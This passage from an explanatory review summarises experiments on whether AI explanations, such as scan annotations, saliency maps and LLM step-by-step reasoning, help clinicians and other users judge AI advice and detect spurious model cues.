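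Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports the lead author's explanation that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion in the first place. But when physicians saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points with written explanations.

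*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with the prediction plus annotations marked on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice. With annotations, participants rejected correct advice less often and performed better, particularly on difficult scans that did show a bleed.

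*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports figures from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. For a clinician who is right 80% of the time, that would raise accuracy to 88%. The 1.84 figure overstates what the annotations added, because it includes the benefit of the prediction itself and leaves out the 20% of cases in which the AI was wrong.

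In Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues' *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw heatmaps and similar parts of training images. The second improvement wasn't statistically significant, though the clinicians' confidence rose slightly. Some did worse with the explanations, and neither their age nor their experience predicted who would benefit. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

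*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists benefited from reading a model's written reasoning. The 101 participants each diagnosed 20 cases, and some had help from GPT-4, an older model. Those who read its step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw its standard answer, which had little or no explanation. But GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't, and that extra correct answer could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points.

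### Finding a flaw nobody has pointed out

For the paper that introduced LIME, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations of its predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this was a very simple case with an obvious bias. Anyone can recognise snow in a highlighted area and knows that it isn't part of a wolf.

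In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder problem of detecting a cue that users don't know to look for. They trained models to rely on chosen cues, then tested several kinds of explanation, including attributions. The explanations were ineffective when users didn't know the cue, especially if it was one like a blurred background. Attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it didn't.

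Nicolson and colleagues note that a saliency map shows where a model's evidence is but not what about that area matters, which helps explain this result. If a map highlights the background, someone still has to think of blur as a possible reason and test it, for example by sharpening the background and running the model again.

### When explanations helped

The clearest benefits came when people could check an explanation against something in front of them. Students could reread the passage in a logic question, and radiologists could look for blood where an annotation pointed. A verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the reader has to translate the words into shapes. Five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants in all, suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain, according to SmarterArticles. On this view, an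 explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easier.

People also need the knowledge to check properly. A lay person can look at a mole after reading that its border is irregular, but may not know that harmless moles can have irregular borders too. Because the studies differed in their tasks, models and participants, none of them shows how much ease of checking matters on its own.

These checks test whether an answer is right rather than whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Annotations could therefore help with every scan in a study without revealing that the model depends on a printed marker. People's ability to predict the model's answers improved most when they received feedback on 50 of its past answers. A developer who keeps a log of predictions could give this feedback to any new user.
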